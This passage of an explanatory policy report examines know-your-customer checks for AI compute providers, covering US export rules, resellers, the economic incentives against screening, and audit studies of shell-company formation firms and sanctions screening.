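# Know-your-customer duties and incentives for AI cloud and compute providers

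## What is being sold, and what does knowing the customer involve?

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks are the steps a business takes to find out who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the service for, and to keep that information current. Banks have run such checks for decades. In 2023, US law did not require them of compute providers, the companies that rent out the computing power of AI chips. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) pointed this out and made an early, detailed proposal for such a requirement. A provider earns money from every customer it accepts, but much of the harm a bad customer does falls on other people. Governments have begun to respond. The most recent response is the US remote access rule, in force since 19 November 2026, which restricts the supply of advanced chips to data centres that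 rent large amounts of computing power to companies from China and certain other countries.

A provider sells time on a machine. The customer logs in over the internet, runs its own software and pays by the hour or under a longer contract, while the chips stay where they are. The industry calls this infrastructure as a service (IaaS). A company that rents out chips can meter how much each customer uses and cut a customer off, whereas one that sells a chip outright usually loses track of it on delivery. Egan and Heim built much of their case on that difference.

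### From the chip to the person using it

Most AI developers rent computing power because building their own data centers is expensive. Training a large model takes thousands of chips in one place, fast connections between them, and land, power and cooling. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) attributes the concentration of the cloud computing business to these economies of scale.

The largest sellers are the hyperscalers, a few very large general cloud companies. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud together hold 65% of the world cloud market, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026). That figure includes services such as web hosting and databases, and the three companies do not publish how much of their revenue comes from AI, so their share of AI chip rental could be quite different.

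Neoclouds are newer, smaller companies that mainly rent out AI chips. ABI Research, a market research firm, finds three business models among them. Some build their own data centres. Others put their chips in someone else's building, an arrangement called colocation. A third group owns no hardware and rents chip capacity from hyperscalers or other providers. These neoclouds are in effect resellers, and the owner of the chips may never meet their customers.

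A neocloud in a colocation building rents space and power from a landlord. The landlord ordinarily has no reason to know who logs in to the machines.

One cloud provider can also be another's customer. Capacity's *What is a neocloud* reports that Microsoft, itself a hyperscaler, signed a $9.7 billion contract with the neocloud IREN. Microsoft is one of the best-known companies in the world, but if it passes the capacity on, IREN can't tell whose work runs on the chips just from knowing that Microsoft is its customer.

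How much a seller learns about a customer in the ordinary course of business depends on the size of the deal. The largest neocloud contracts run for years and cover roughly 100,000 chips, according to Measured AI's *Neoclouds*, and signing one involves lawyers and a credit check. Self-serve offers are at the other end, and a customer can open an account without speaking to a salesperson. *Agora* (2025), a survey of six neoclouds and four hyperscalers, found that both kinds of company bill by the second mainly in these flexible offers. Customers there can switch suppliers easily, so any check that slows them down gives them a reason to go elsewhere.

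### Why governments want to know who rents

Governments give three reasons for wanting checks, and each calls for somewhat different information.

One concern is misuse. Egan and Heim worried that advanced models could automate cyberattacks or help non-experts make biological weapons. The US government's reasons for the November 2026 rule include cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and faster development of weapons of mass destruction, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Verifying customers' names lets a provider refuse known offenders and gives investigators somewhere to start after an attack. But Egan and Heim proposed checks only above a high threshold of computing power, and they conceded that some models already raising concerns about biochemical weapons need far less. A government worried mainly about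 misuse would therefore have to check many more customers, probably less thoroughly.

Another reason is to enforce export controls, the laws that require a government licence before certain goods or technology go abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on civilian goods that also have military uses, under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS has had advanced AI chips on its control list since October 2022.

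BIS decides which chips count partly by total processing performance (TPP). To compute it, take the number of operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiply by the length of each operation in bits, and use the highest result across the bit lengths the chip supports. An AMD MI325X performs 1,300 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives 1,300 × 16 = 20,800, the example in Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Washington's new AI accelerator export rules*. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,832. Under the thresholds that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explained when BIS revised them in 2023, a data-centre chip needs a regular licence for controlled destinations in either of two cases:

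- its TPP is 4,800 or more;
- its TPP is 1,600 or more and its performance density (TPP per square millimetre of chip) is at least 5.92.

The 2023 revision also requires a licence for sales almost anywhere in the world if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. BIS lists the embargoed countries, which include China, Russia and Iran, as Country Group D:5. Some sales that require a licence can still be approved. The Commerce Department now considers applications to sell China some chips, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case, according to the Tom's Hardware article *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China*.

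For years BIS held that supplying computing capacity was a service and shipped nothing to the user, so a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could rent one in a third country. CSET observed in 2023 that providers did not have to record where their customers were. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the remote access rule departs from BIS's earlier position. Under that rule, the most important fact about a customer is who its ultimate parent is.

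The remaining reason is to see who is training powerful models. The amount of computing power a customer buys roughly indicates what it can build, and the provider already counts chip-hours for billing. *Governing Through the Cloud* describes providers as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, comparable to airlines that check passengers' identities and may have to refuse boarding. This purpose requires good information about a small number of very large customers. Customer checks miss companies that train on their own chips and have no outside supplier, so *Governing Through the Cloud* says internal use should be covered too.

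### What a customer check consists of

US banks acquired their duties gradually. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required them to report cash transactions above $10,000, identify the people making them and keep records, according to the *History of Anti-Money Laundering Laws* by FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that administers the act. According to Egan and Heim, regulators did not enforce the reporting duty until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. Some customers responded by splitting their cash into amounts below the limit, a practice called structuring. Congress prohibited this in 1986, in the law that made money laundering a federal crime. In 1989 the G7 countries founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) to set international standards. A US law of 1992 introduced the suspicious activity report, which a bank files when it suspects that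 a customer's transactions are criminal, and the Patriot Act of 2001 tightened customer identification. Banks had until May 2018 to start looking behind corporate customers, by identifying and verifying anyone with 25% or more of a company's equity or significant responsibility for controlling it, under the rule explained in RegAlert's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016).

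The core of the modern procedure is in FATF's tenth recommendation, which its Caribbean affiliate publishes as CFATF's *Recommendation 10*. Egan and Heim adapted the bank procedure to compute, and the two together give the following order:

1. **Identify** the customer: its name, legal form, registered office, directors and tax number.
2. **Verify** those details against reliable, independent evidence, such as a company register, since a customer can type anything into a form.
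3. **Find the beneficial owner**, the individual who ultimately owns or controls the customer, whatever name is on the contract. Getting there means tracing any parent companies in between.
4. **Screen** all these names against government lists, such as US sanctions lists and BIS's Entity List of foreign organisations under special export restrictions.
5. **Ask the purpose** of the purchase.
6. **Monitor** the account for activity that does not fit the stated purpose.
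7. **Keep records** of what was supplied, and of refusals.
8. **Report** suspicious or high-risk customers to the authorities.

A bank that cannot complete the identity, ownership or purpose steps must turn the customer away. It also adjusts its effort to the risk. This part of the standard fits cloud computing less well, because FATF's examples of higher risk include customers from abroad and business done without meeting face to face. Both are common among ordinary cloud customers, so a provider needs more informative signs of risk than a bank might.

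### One customer, followed through the chain

Tamarind, an invented start-up, rents 500 H100s for a year to train a speech-recognition model. It is three months old and has its registered office in Dublin. A holding company in the British Virgin Islands owns 80% of it, and a firm in Shenzhen owns the holding company. Tamarind signs with a reseller. The reseller buys from a neocloud, which owns the chips and keeps them in a landlord's building. At $2.65 per chip-hour, Measured AI's May 2026 price for one-year H100 rentals, the bill is about $11.6 million.

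| Step | What it would reveal about Tamarind | Who is placed to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | An Irish company and its directors | Reseller |
| Verify | The company exists, and is three months old | Reseller |
| Find the beneficial owner | The parent in Shenzhen, and the people who own or control it | Reseller, if it asks for papers on the holding company and the firm behind it |
| Screen | No name on a list, but a restricted-country company all the same | Anyone who has the owners' names |
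| Ask the purpose | Speech recognition, in Tamarind's own words | Reseller; the neocloud's engineers could judge whether the order fits |
| Monitor | Whether 500 chips run day and night as a single cluster | Neocloud |
| Keep records | Names in one file, chip-hours in another | Reseller and neocloud, each with half |
| Report | A new company, an opaque owner and a large order | Whoever can put the two files together |

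Tamarind would pass a screening that checked only its name. Its parent's address is what matters for export control, and finding it requires tracing the shares from Dublin through the British Virgin Islands. The reseller is the one in a position to ask. The neocloud's contractual customer is the reseller, so the neocloud could perform every check perfectly and still learn only about the reseller. Egan and Heim saw this gap, and their list has the provider investigate anyone to whom its customer sublets the capacity.

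The neocloud knows things the reseller may not. Each H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so 500 of them running all year could perform at most about 1.6 × 10²⁵. A government trying to find out who is training large models would want this sort of figure, and the neocloud can calculate it without opening any of Tamarind's files. It is harder for the neocloud to tell whether the chips are being used for a speech model or something else. Some providers sell "confidential" computing, which makes it technically impossible for them to look at a customer's data.

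Finding the Shenzhen parent would not by itself make the rental illegal, because the 500 chips total about 7.9 million TPP, below the 12 million at which the remote access rule begins to require a licence. But a provider that has never traced the owner cannot know that it should be keeping track of this total.

### What counts as knowing

Many duties in export law depend on what the seller knew. BIS's definition of knowledge includes being sure of a fact and being aware of a "high probability" that it is true. Officials may infer that awareness from evidence that a person consciously disregarded known facts or wilfully avoided learning them.

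A seller's duty to ask questions usually begins with a red flag, or warning sign. BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* lists examples: a customer with little or no business background, a buyer reluctant to say what the product is for, a small bakery ordering sophisticated lasers. Tamarind's age would probably count as a red flag. If there is no red flag, and no other provision requires more, the exporter has "no affirmative duty" to check what the customer tells it. If there is one, the exporter must inquire, and if doubts remain, it must drop the deal or take the matter to BIS. BIS wrote this guidance for exporters of goods, software and technology, and CSET noted in 2023 that it did not cover cloud services.

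The guidance also tells companies not to "self-blind". For example, a firm may not tell its sales staff to keep customers from mentioning the end use. BIS can also treat what one employee knows as known to the whole company. BIS recently applied its broad definition of knowledge in a case against an exporter of chip-design software over sales to China. It and the Justice Department announced a $140 million resolution in July 2025. NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025) explains that the BIS part of the settlement was based on both what the company knew and what it had reason to know, including its awareness that something was highly probable.

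## Why might a seller of compute prefer not to check its buyers?

A provider that checks its customers pays for the checks and loses some business because of them, while most of the benefit goes to people outside the deal. A small model, with no fines or legal duties yet, shows what determines whether a provider would check anyway.

### The seller's decision

In this example, a provider is deciding whether to run a thorough check on every new applicant, which would include tracing the applicant's owners and asking what the chips are for. A "bad" applicant would use the chips in a way that harms others, for example to prepare a cyberattack or get around export controls. Bad applicants pay their bills like everyone else. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

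| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| m | Yearly margin on a customer | $2 million |
| c | Cost of one check | $20,000 |
| b | Share of applicants who are bad | 2% |
| d | Share of bad applicants that a check catches | 70% |
| a | Share of honest applicants who leave because of the check | 1% |
| H | Harm to others from each bad customer | $20 million |

For each applicant, the provider pays $20,000 for the check itself. It also gives up the margin on the bad customers it turns away, which averages d × b × m = 0.7 × 0.02 × $2 million = $28,000. And it loses the honest customers who find the check too slow or too nosy, at a cost of a × (1 − b) × m = 0.01 × 0.98 × $2 million = $19,600. Altogether:

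c + dbm + a(1 − b)m = $67,600.

Checking an applicant spares other people d × b × H = $280,000. Even if the provider's losses are counted in full as losses to society, the net gain to society is $212,400 per applicant. But the provider receives none of the $280,000, so it does not check.

The provider doesn't count the harm, H, in its calculation, so its decision would be the same if the harm rose from $20 million to $2 billion. A cheaper check wouldn't change the decision either, because even a free check that annoyed nobody would cost the provider $28,000 in lost margin from bad customers.

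Whether society should want the check does depend on the numbers. Changing one at a time, the check is worthwhile as long as:

- each bad customer does more than about $4.8 million of harm;
- more than about 0.32% of applicants, or one in 315, are bad;
- the check catches more than 11% of them;
- fewer than about 12% of honest applicants leave.

A provider with almost no bad applicants would waste money by checking everyone this thoroughly. The model also leaves out what the computing power is worth to customers. If an honest start-up abandons its project because of the paperwork, it loses that value, and the provider loses its margin.

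A customer renting about 85 H100s all year would earn a seller about $2 million before depreciation. This estimate uses the $4.50 an hour that Nebius, a neocloud, has charged for an H100 since October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. At that price, a chip brings in about $39,400 a year. The estimate also assumes a 60% gross margin, as McKinsey's *The evolution of neoclouds and their next moves* puts margins on basic chip rental at 55 to 65% before depreciation. It leaves out depreciation because a chip loses value whether or not anyone rents it. Tamarind, the invented start-up with a parent in Shenzhen, would bring in about $7 million with its 500 chips, even at the lower price it pays.

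### Harm that falls on outsiders

Economists call a cost that a deal imposes on people outside it an externality. Hua and Spier (2024), in *Holding Platforms Liable*, analyse one in a setting close to compute rental. They model an online platform that charges firms for access to its users and can spend money to detect and block harmful firms. A share λ of the firms is harmful, the platform catches a fraction e of them at a cost c(e), and each firm that stays pays a price p. If the platform owes victims nothing, its profit is

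(1 − e)λp + (1 − λ)p − c(e).

Catching more harmful firms shrinks the first term and raises the cost at the end, so the platform earns most when e is zero. The victims in the basic version are the platform's own users, but Hua and Spier note that the analysis would be the same for bystanders or society at large.

Hua and Spier also assume that harmful firms gain more from access than safe ones do. If nobody makes the harmful firms pay for the damage they cause, they are willing to pay more for access, so a higher price drives the safe firms away first. Something similar may hold for compute, because a company that cannot legally buy advanced chips has fewer alternatives to renting and so may accept a higher price. Hua and Spier rule out the platform charging a firm extra after finding it harmful, and they point out that such pricing would give the platform more reason to keep harmful firms.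 A compute provider could charge such a buyer extra, since it can set whatever price it likes when it negotiates a large contract in private.

A seller's reluctance to check its buyers matters because bad customers may not have to pay for the harm they do. A shell company set up for one rental has few assets to seize, and its owners may live where the victims can't sue them. If bad customers did have to pay, they would have no reason to rent the chips.

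### Rivals who check less

The share of honest customers who leave, *a*, depends on what other sellers do. If rivals open accounts in minutes and *a* rises to 5%, checking costs the provider $146,000 per applicant. If every provider ran the same check, honest customers would have nowhere easier to go, so *a* would fall towards zero and the cost to $48,000. A provider that wants to check for ethical reasons therefore has some reason to favour a rule that also binds its competitors, although it would still earn most if nobody checked.

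Neoclouds have little room to absorb such costs. McKinsey counts more than 100 of them worldwide and says that sellers of basic chip rental differ little and compete mainly on price. In its example for an Nvidia B200 chip, operating profit is only 8% of revenue, before interest on debt. If the seller earns the same margin on the customer in the model, it makes about $267,000 of operating profit a year from that customer, and the $67,600 cost of checking takes about a quarter of the first year's profit.

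Rivals also make a check less effective. As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, a customer refused by one provider can split its work among several others or take it to another country. The harm then happens anyway, and a rival collects the margin. If honest customers who leave also buy elsewhere, the lost margins stay within the industry, and society's cost is just the $20,000 check plus the margin on bad customers who can't buy from anyone. In that case, on the model's numbers, the check is still worthwhile for society if at least 8% of the refused bad customers fail to find another seller.

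A manager whose competitors ask no questions could reasonably worry that checking buyers would drive them away. *Governing Through the Cloud* says its proposal will succeed only if many countries adopt it, since developers could otherwise move to places with weaker oversight. But it expects duties that apply only to very large workloads to have a limited effect on competition. The largest customers already deal with lawyers and credit checks, so a few more questions are unlikely to drive them away.

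### Chips bought on credit

A seller that refuses a buyer loses the whole margin on the sale if the chips then sit idle, but if other customers are waiting, it loses only the margin for the days it takes to bring in the next one.

A provider in debt can less easily afford idle machines, and CoreWeave, a publicly traded US neocloud, owes a great deal. Its debt was $21.4 billion at the end of 2025, according to its first-quarter report to investors, *Form 10-Q* (2026). By the end of September 2026 it owed about $46.9 billion, according to CNA's *CoreWeave raises revenue forecast as AI demand defies growing doubts* (2026). CoreWeave (2026) reported interest costs of $846 million for the third quarter, about four times its operating income of $207 million. In October, prices of credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower fails to repay, implied a 60% chance that CoreWeave would default,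 according to The Daily Upside's *Is CoreWeave's Tapestry of Debt Unraveling?*

Around the end of 2025, falling prices, unused capacity and debt could push a neocloud to take any customer it could get. According to McKinsey, the hourly price of renting an H100 fell from $3.00 in 2023 to $2.00 in 2025. Returns on basic rental stopped growing if providers rented out less than 80% of their capacity, and interest payments quickly used up what was left.

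The market was very different in 2026. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told analysts in August that near-term capacity was "effectively sold out", according to Fortune (2026). In November he claimed that qualified demand was ten times available capacity through the end of 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *CoreWeave Says Demand Is Outstripping Capacity*. He also told analysts that the company was holding back some capacity it could sell immediately, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026). The same article reports that rents for older chips rose 30 to 50% in one quarter.

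A chief executive whose share price has just collapsed has good reason to sound confident, but compute prices also suggest that demand is strong. Nebius raised its H100 price by 17% in October and its B300 price by 21%. CoreWeave also has some protection against unsold capacity, because Nvidia has agreed to buy it until April 2032.

The shortage makes refusals much cheaper. If the provider fills a refused customer's place within two weeks, the cost of lost business falls from $47,600 to about $1,800 per applicant, and the total cost of checking falls from $67,600 to about $21,800. Fear of idle chips is therefore a poor explanation for weak checks at a large neocloud in late 2026, although it may still explain them at a smaller one that has trouble finding customers. But checking still costs the provider money, and the shortage gives it no reason to check.

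An indebted provider wants the customers in its queue to pay, preferably early. CoreWeave expected about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits in the three months after its November announcement. A bad customer with rich backers can pay up front as easily as an honest one, and perhaps more easily than an honest start-up.

Dependence on a few buyers creates a related problem. CoreWeave earned about 65% of its revenue from two customers in the first quarter of 2026. A year earlier, a single customer accounted for about 72%. Its backlog of signed contracts has become less concentrated, with no customer making up more than 35% at the end of 2025, down from 85% at the start of the year, according to CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*.

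CoreWeave's large customers include Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI. A seller that gets most of its revenue from two buyers can't easily insist on knowing whether they pass capacity on to someone else. The problem is worse for a small neocloud whose main customer is an obscure company, because if it asks who owns the customer and dislikes the answer, it may have to choose between keeping the customer and closing down.

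### Salespeople and resellers

The model treats the provider as a single decision-maker, but its salespeople have their own incentives. Suppose a salesperson earns a commission of 3% of first-year revenue. At a 60% margin, the customer in the model brings in about $3.3 million of revenue, so the commission is about $100,000. The salesperson loses it if the compliance department refuses the customer, but will probably have already spent it if the company accepts the customer and the harm comes to light two years later.

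The salesperson is also the first to hear things like a remark about an office in Shenzhen, and the compliance department learns of them only if someone writes them down. Companies can reduce this conflict of interest by paying commissions late or taking them back when a customer turns out to be bad. There is little public evidence on how compute providers pay their sales staff. CoreWeave's spending on sales and marketing rose from $11 million in the first quarter of 2025 to $69 million a year later, so its selling effort is growing, but these totals don't show what it pays in commissions.

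Resellers, like the one Tamarind signed with, weaken the provider's incentive further. CoreWeave sells partly through intermediaries and agents, and warns investors that it cannot be sure parties it doesn't control have obeyed the export rules. If a provider can check only the reseller, and so catches 5% of bad end users instead of 70%, the check saves others only $20,000 per applicant but costs the provider $41,600. The check is then no longer worthwhile even for society as a whole.

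Checking an end user costs the reseller a larger share of its earnings than it would cost the provider, because the reseller's margin is smaller. If the reseller earns $200,000 a year from the customer and the provider earns $2 million, a $20,000 check would take a tenth of the reseller's earnings but a hundredth of the provider's. Without outside pressure, neither company has a reason to check the end user, and the provider can truthfully say that its direct customer, the reseller, is a respectable business.

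Ordinary customers who have rented more computing power than they need can also become resellers. TechRadar's *Why 95% of enterprise GPUs sit idle* takes its figure from a Cast AI report on about 23,000 clusters at the three largest cloud companies. The article's author works for a marketplace that rents out spare computing power, and Cast AI sells software for cutting waste, so both have an interest in a high number. Customers have already paid for these idle chips, so the figure does not contradict the shortage at providers. A company can recover some of the cost by subletting chips it doesn't use, and the original provider may never hear of the new user.

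### Preferring not to know

In the model, the seller gains nothing by learning that a customer is dangerous, because it can only use the information to turn away a paying customer. A manager with a conscience has a further reason not to check, because it is harder to keep a customer they know is dangerous than one they haven't asked about.

Psychologists and economists study this behaviour, called wilful or strategic ignorance, with a variant of the dictator game. One participant, the dictator, picks between options that set the payment for both players. The dictator knows which option pays them most but not whether it helps or hurts the other player, and can find out before choosing. *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences* varied what the dictator had to do to stay ignorant:

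| What the dictator had to do | Share who stayed ignorant |
|---|---|
| Click to find out; doing nothing meant ignorance | 45% |
| Click either way | 25% |
| Click to stay ignorant | 3% |

Most of those who stayed ignorant in the first version apparently did so because it was the default, not because they were determined to. A sign-up form that lets a corporate customer leave the "ultimate owner" box empty resembles that version. More employees would presumably ask about ownership if, as in the last version, they had to choose ignorance explicitly, for example by ticking "I have decided not to ask who owns this company".

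The comparison is imperfect because the dictators in the experiment had no sales target or boss, and a firm with $2 million at stake may tick the box. Other experiments find the same avoidance, but its size varies considerably between settings. Serra-Garcia and Szech (2019) mention examples from outside the laboratory: art collectors and museum managers who ignore the origins of possibly stolen works, and managers who avoid information about unethical behaviour in their own companies.

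A company can also organise itself to avoid learning about its buyers, by assigning nobody to trace who owns them or by keeping billing data from the compliance staff. Rules that punish a seller only for what it knows can make such arrangements more attractive.

### The seller's own reasons to check

Providers run some checks without being told to, because some bad customers cost them money. The clearest case is a thief who opens an account with a stolen card and uses the chips to mine cryptocurrency. The thief keeps the coins and the cardholder disputes the charge, so the provider has to pay for the electricity and loses chip time it could have sold to someone else.

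The same model explains why providers guard against this. In a hypothetical case, a self-serve account has a margin of $2,000 a year, and an automatic card and phone check costs $1. The check catches 70% of thieves, who make up 2% of applicants, and causes 1% of honest customers to give up. Turning a thief away now saves money, so the only costs per applicant are the $1 check and an average of $19.60 in lost honest business. The check pays for itself if an average thief would run up more than about $1,470 in unpaid use. A server with eight H100s, at $4.50 per chip-hour, reaches that amount in 41 hours.

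Larger customers can do more damage by going bankrupt. CoreWeave lists customer insolvency as a risk, especially among young AI companies, and a lender or seller facing that risk checks carefully who would cover the customer's debts, which can reveal an owner. If Tamarind, three months old, wanted a year of chips on credit, any sensible seller would ask who would pay the $11.6 million if Tamarind could not. But the seller would be asking only to make sure it got paid, so a rich parent company in Shenzhen would reassure it. If Tamarind paid in advance, the seller would have no credit risk and therefore no financial reason to ask.

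Fraud checks would not flag Tamarind either, because it uses its own card and has paid to run the chips day and night for a year.

A provider might check its buyers to protect its reputation, which would suffer if its chips were found to have trained a model used in an attack. CoreWeave warns that controversial uses of AI by its customers could damage its brand. The best evidence on the cost of such damage comes from finance. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) examines how companies' share prices changed when British regulators announced penalties against them. The regulators announced each case once, with full details of the penalty, so the researchers could separate the fine from the rest of the fall in share price.

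When the misconduct had hurt customers or investors, the reputational loss was nearly nine times the fine. Misconduct that hurt third parties brought no such loss, and in the 2011 version of Armour, Mayer and Polo's study, fines for it had, if anything, a weakly positive effect on the share price.

This makes sense if reputation works mainly through people who do business with the company. People leave a bank that cheats its customers. Hua and Spier reach a similar result for retail platforms. If buyers can see how carefully a platform screens sellers, and bear all the harm themselves, they pay less when screening is poor, which gives the platform its own reason to screen. But an honest company renting chips loses nothing when its provider also rents to a front for a foreign military, so it has little reason to leave or demand a lower price. The reputation study covers financial firms and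 the kinds of wrongdoing regulators ordinarily fine, and a deadly attack traced to one provider could well bring a harsher reaction.

Some companies have a stronger reason to check buyers, which is the possible loss of government contracts. CoreWeave lists debarment, a ban on selling to the US government, among the possible consequences of breaking export and sanctions laws, along with the loss of its own export privileges. In the model, checking an applicant costs $67,600 and keeps out an average of 0.014 bad customers, so it pays only if each bad customer would cost the seller more than about $4.8 million on average. If a bad customer has a 5% chance of being discovered, the loss upon discovery has to be about $97 million. A hyperscaler with large government contracts could lose that much, but a small neocloud with no government business may not be worth $97 million in total.

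Every neocloud needs chips. Three suppliers, including Nvidia, accounted for 76% of CoreWeave's purchases in 2024, according to Verdict's *Neoclouds: new class of specialised cloud providers entering AI infrastructure scene* (2026). According to McKinsey, chip makers also give neoclouds early access to new chips and help with financing. A neocloud that expected its supplier to cut it off over a bad customer would have a strong reason to check its customers, even those that paid promptly. But the supplier earns money on every chip it sells and would rather not lose a buyer, so it has much the same reasons as the neocloud not to ask.

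## Do sellers in other trades check buyers when checking costs them sales?

Few companies will admit that they don't check their customers, so some researchers have posed as customers and recorded how sellers responded. They have tested banks, makers of synthetic DNA, and firms that set up companies. As in compute rental, checks in these trades take sellers' time, lose them customers, and mostly protect third parties.

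### Buying a company without showing a passport

For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman emailed more than 3,700 firms that set up companies for clients, across 182 countries, and asked for a shell company. A shell company has no staff or business of its own but can hold bank accounts, own property and sign contracts. Most have lawful uses. FATF, which also sets the standard for bank customer checks, requires governments to make sure the authorities can find out who owns shell companies. In practice, that depends on whether the firm that sets up the company collects the owner's identity documents.

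The researchers sent firms 7,466 emails from 21 invented consultants, asking what a company would cost and which identity documents the firm needed. In the basic version, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. Other versions changed a few details. The researchers assigned the versions to firms at random, so consistent differences in the replies should come from those details.

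In 48% of the replies, the firm was willing to sell without proper identification, meaning a certified copy of a passport or similar document. That includes the 22% that asked for no documents at all. About a quarter did ask for proper identification and the rest refused the business, according to the breakdown in Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*

The table shows the international results as shares of all emails sent. Most US firms were in a separate sample.

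| What the email added | No reply | Refused | Wanted certified ID | Wanted weaker ID | Wanted no ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (basic version) | 44.9% | 11.1% | 18.9% | 16.5% | 8.7% |
| Offer to pay extra for confidentiality | 49.9% | 12.3% | 14.2% | 17.6% | 6.0% |
| Mention of the international rule | 48.6% | 9.2% | 16.9% | 16.4% | 9.0% |
| Mention of the rule and of penalties | 49.6% | 7.6% | 15.9% | 19.3% | 7.6% |
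| Signs of corruption | 53.6% | 8.4% | 15.2% | 14.0% | 8.9% |
| Signs of terrorist financing | 58.1% | 10.1% | 15.3% | 11.1% | 5.4% |

When the customer offered extra money, the share of firms asking for certified identification fell from 18.9% to 14.2%. Findley and colleagues call this fall precipitous in their summary, which seems too strong because it only just passes the usual test of statistical significance, in a study that made many comparisons. The share offering to set up a company without asking for documents also fell, but that change could easily be due to chance. So there is only weak evidence that firms would drop their checks for money, although one US firm did offer to set up a company anonymously for an extra $25.

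Telling firms about the international rule made no clear difference, so ignorance of it was probably not the main problem. Mentioning penalties under FATF's standards didn't help much either. In the US sample, the share of emails that drew an offer without any documents fell from 11.1% to 7.6% when the email mentioned that the Internal Revenue Service, the tax authority, enforces disclosure. A US firm has more reason to fear its own tax authority than an international body that sets standards for governments.

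The corruption emails came from consultants in countries such as Uzbekistan who worked on government purchasing. They got offers that required no documents about as often as the basic emails did. The terrorism emails came from citizens of countries such as Yemen who lived in Saudi Arabia and worked for Muslim charities. Customers with the terrorism profile would need to approach about 18 firms on average to get an anonymous company, compared with about 12 for the ordinary customer.

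The terrorism emails got fewer replies, but the firms that replied were hardly more careful. Firms required certified identification in 34% of replies to the basic email, 33% to the corruption email and 37% to the terrorism email. Firms worried by an email seem mostly to have ignored it. But most failures to reply had other causes, since 91% of the international firms that never answered also ignored a harmless follow-up asking if they were still in business.

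If compute providers behave like this, they will screen out customers who look suspicious in a first email and learn little about the others. An honest start-up in Lahore might get no answer, while Tamarind, the invented start-up with a parent in Shenzhen, would get a quote because it writes from Dublin.

The results also matter directly to compute providers, because shell companies own some of their customers. Tamarind's holding company is in the British Virgin Islands. To find out who is behind it, a provider may have to rely on documents that a formation firm collected years earlier. If that firm collected nothing, even a careful provider may be unable to identify the owners. Formation firms in tax havens did surprisingly well at checking customers. A customer would have to approach about 25 of them to get an anonymous company, compared with only about eight in rich countries. Delaware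 was among the worst US states, so a holding company there might have hidden Tamarind's owners better.

The 22% figure is a poor guide to how often compute providers skip checks on large contracts. A shell company can cost a few hundred dollars and take a few hours to set up, so a thorough check could use up much of the fee. Tamarind's contract is worth about $11.6 million and would take weeks to negotiate, which leaves enough time and money for a thorough check. Self-serve GPU accounts are more like company formation because they are cheap, quick to open and available to strangers.

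A determined customer can succeed even if only a few sellers are careless. If each email has an 8.7% chance of getting an offer without documents, and the chances are independent, a customer who sends 25 emails has a 90% chance of getting at least one such offer. At the same rate, about nine of 100 neoclouds would be willing to sell without documents. The emails also showed only whether firms asked for documents, and a firm that asks for a passport may not check it carefully.

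### New rules and a war

Findley and colleagues repeated the test in 2020 and 2021, after many governments had tightened their rules on company ownership. Offers without documents had risen slightly, from 8.7% to 10% of emails, while requests for certified identification had fallen from 9.7% to 5.6%. The comparison gives no sign of improvement, though the researchers call it tentative because the two rounds covered different sets of firms.

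One of the main reforms was the public register of company owners. Such registers often require owners to declare themselves but not to provide proof, and the British register had an entry for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". A compute provider that checks ownership against such a register may only be comparing one unverified statement with another.

Laws still seem to make some difference. In the first round, firms were more likely to ask for identification in countries with stricter written rules, although strictness explained only about 17% of the variation between countries. Findley and colleagues also report near-perfect records in several countries that regulate formation firms.

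Findley, Nielson and Sharman later tested a simpler check than tracing an owner, namely noticing that a customer's name is on a sanctions list. In *Testing the Effectiveness of Targeted Financial Sanctions on Russia* (2022), they used the names of six sanctioned Russian officials, changing only the middle initials. For each name, every result on the first page of a Google search mentioned the sanctions or the case behind them.

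In 2019 and 2020, firms in countries that had imposed these sanctions treated the officials much like anyone else. About 78% of emails from sanctioned names got no reply, compared with 76% of those from ordinary names. In each group, about 4% of emails got an offer that did not require proper identification. Only 236 emails used sanctioned names, so the test could have missed a small difference, but not a large one.

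In May 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, 84% of emails from sanctioned names got no reply, compared with 68% of other emails. The relevant sanctions laws had not changed. A sanctioned official needed an average of 14 enquiries to get an anonymous company in 2020 and twice as many by mid-2022, according to UT Austin News' *Sanctions Against Russians Twice as Effective Since Ukraine Invasion* (2023).

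Firms in countries without these sanctions laws also became less willing to answer, so the war probably explains much of the change. The reaction was somewhat stronger where the laws existed, which suggests that both law and public attention contributed. Compute providers might similarly take screening more seriously after a well-publicised case than when a rule is introduced. But the firms again responded mainly by not answering, and about one in five of those that did reply to a sanctioned name were still willing to sell without proper identification.

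### Opening a bank account

Banks have much more to lose than a small company formation firm, because regulators have fined some of them billions of dollars for weak controls. In *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) tested whether banks check riskier customers more closely, as international rules require. They registered real companies around the world and emailed banks to ask for corporate accounts.

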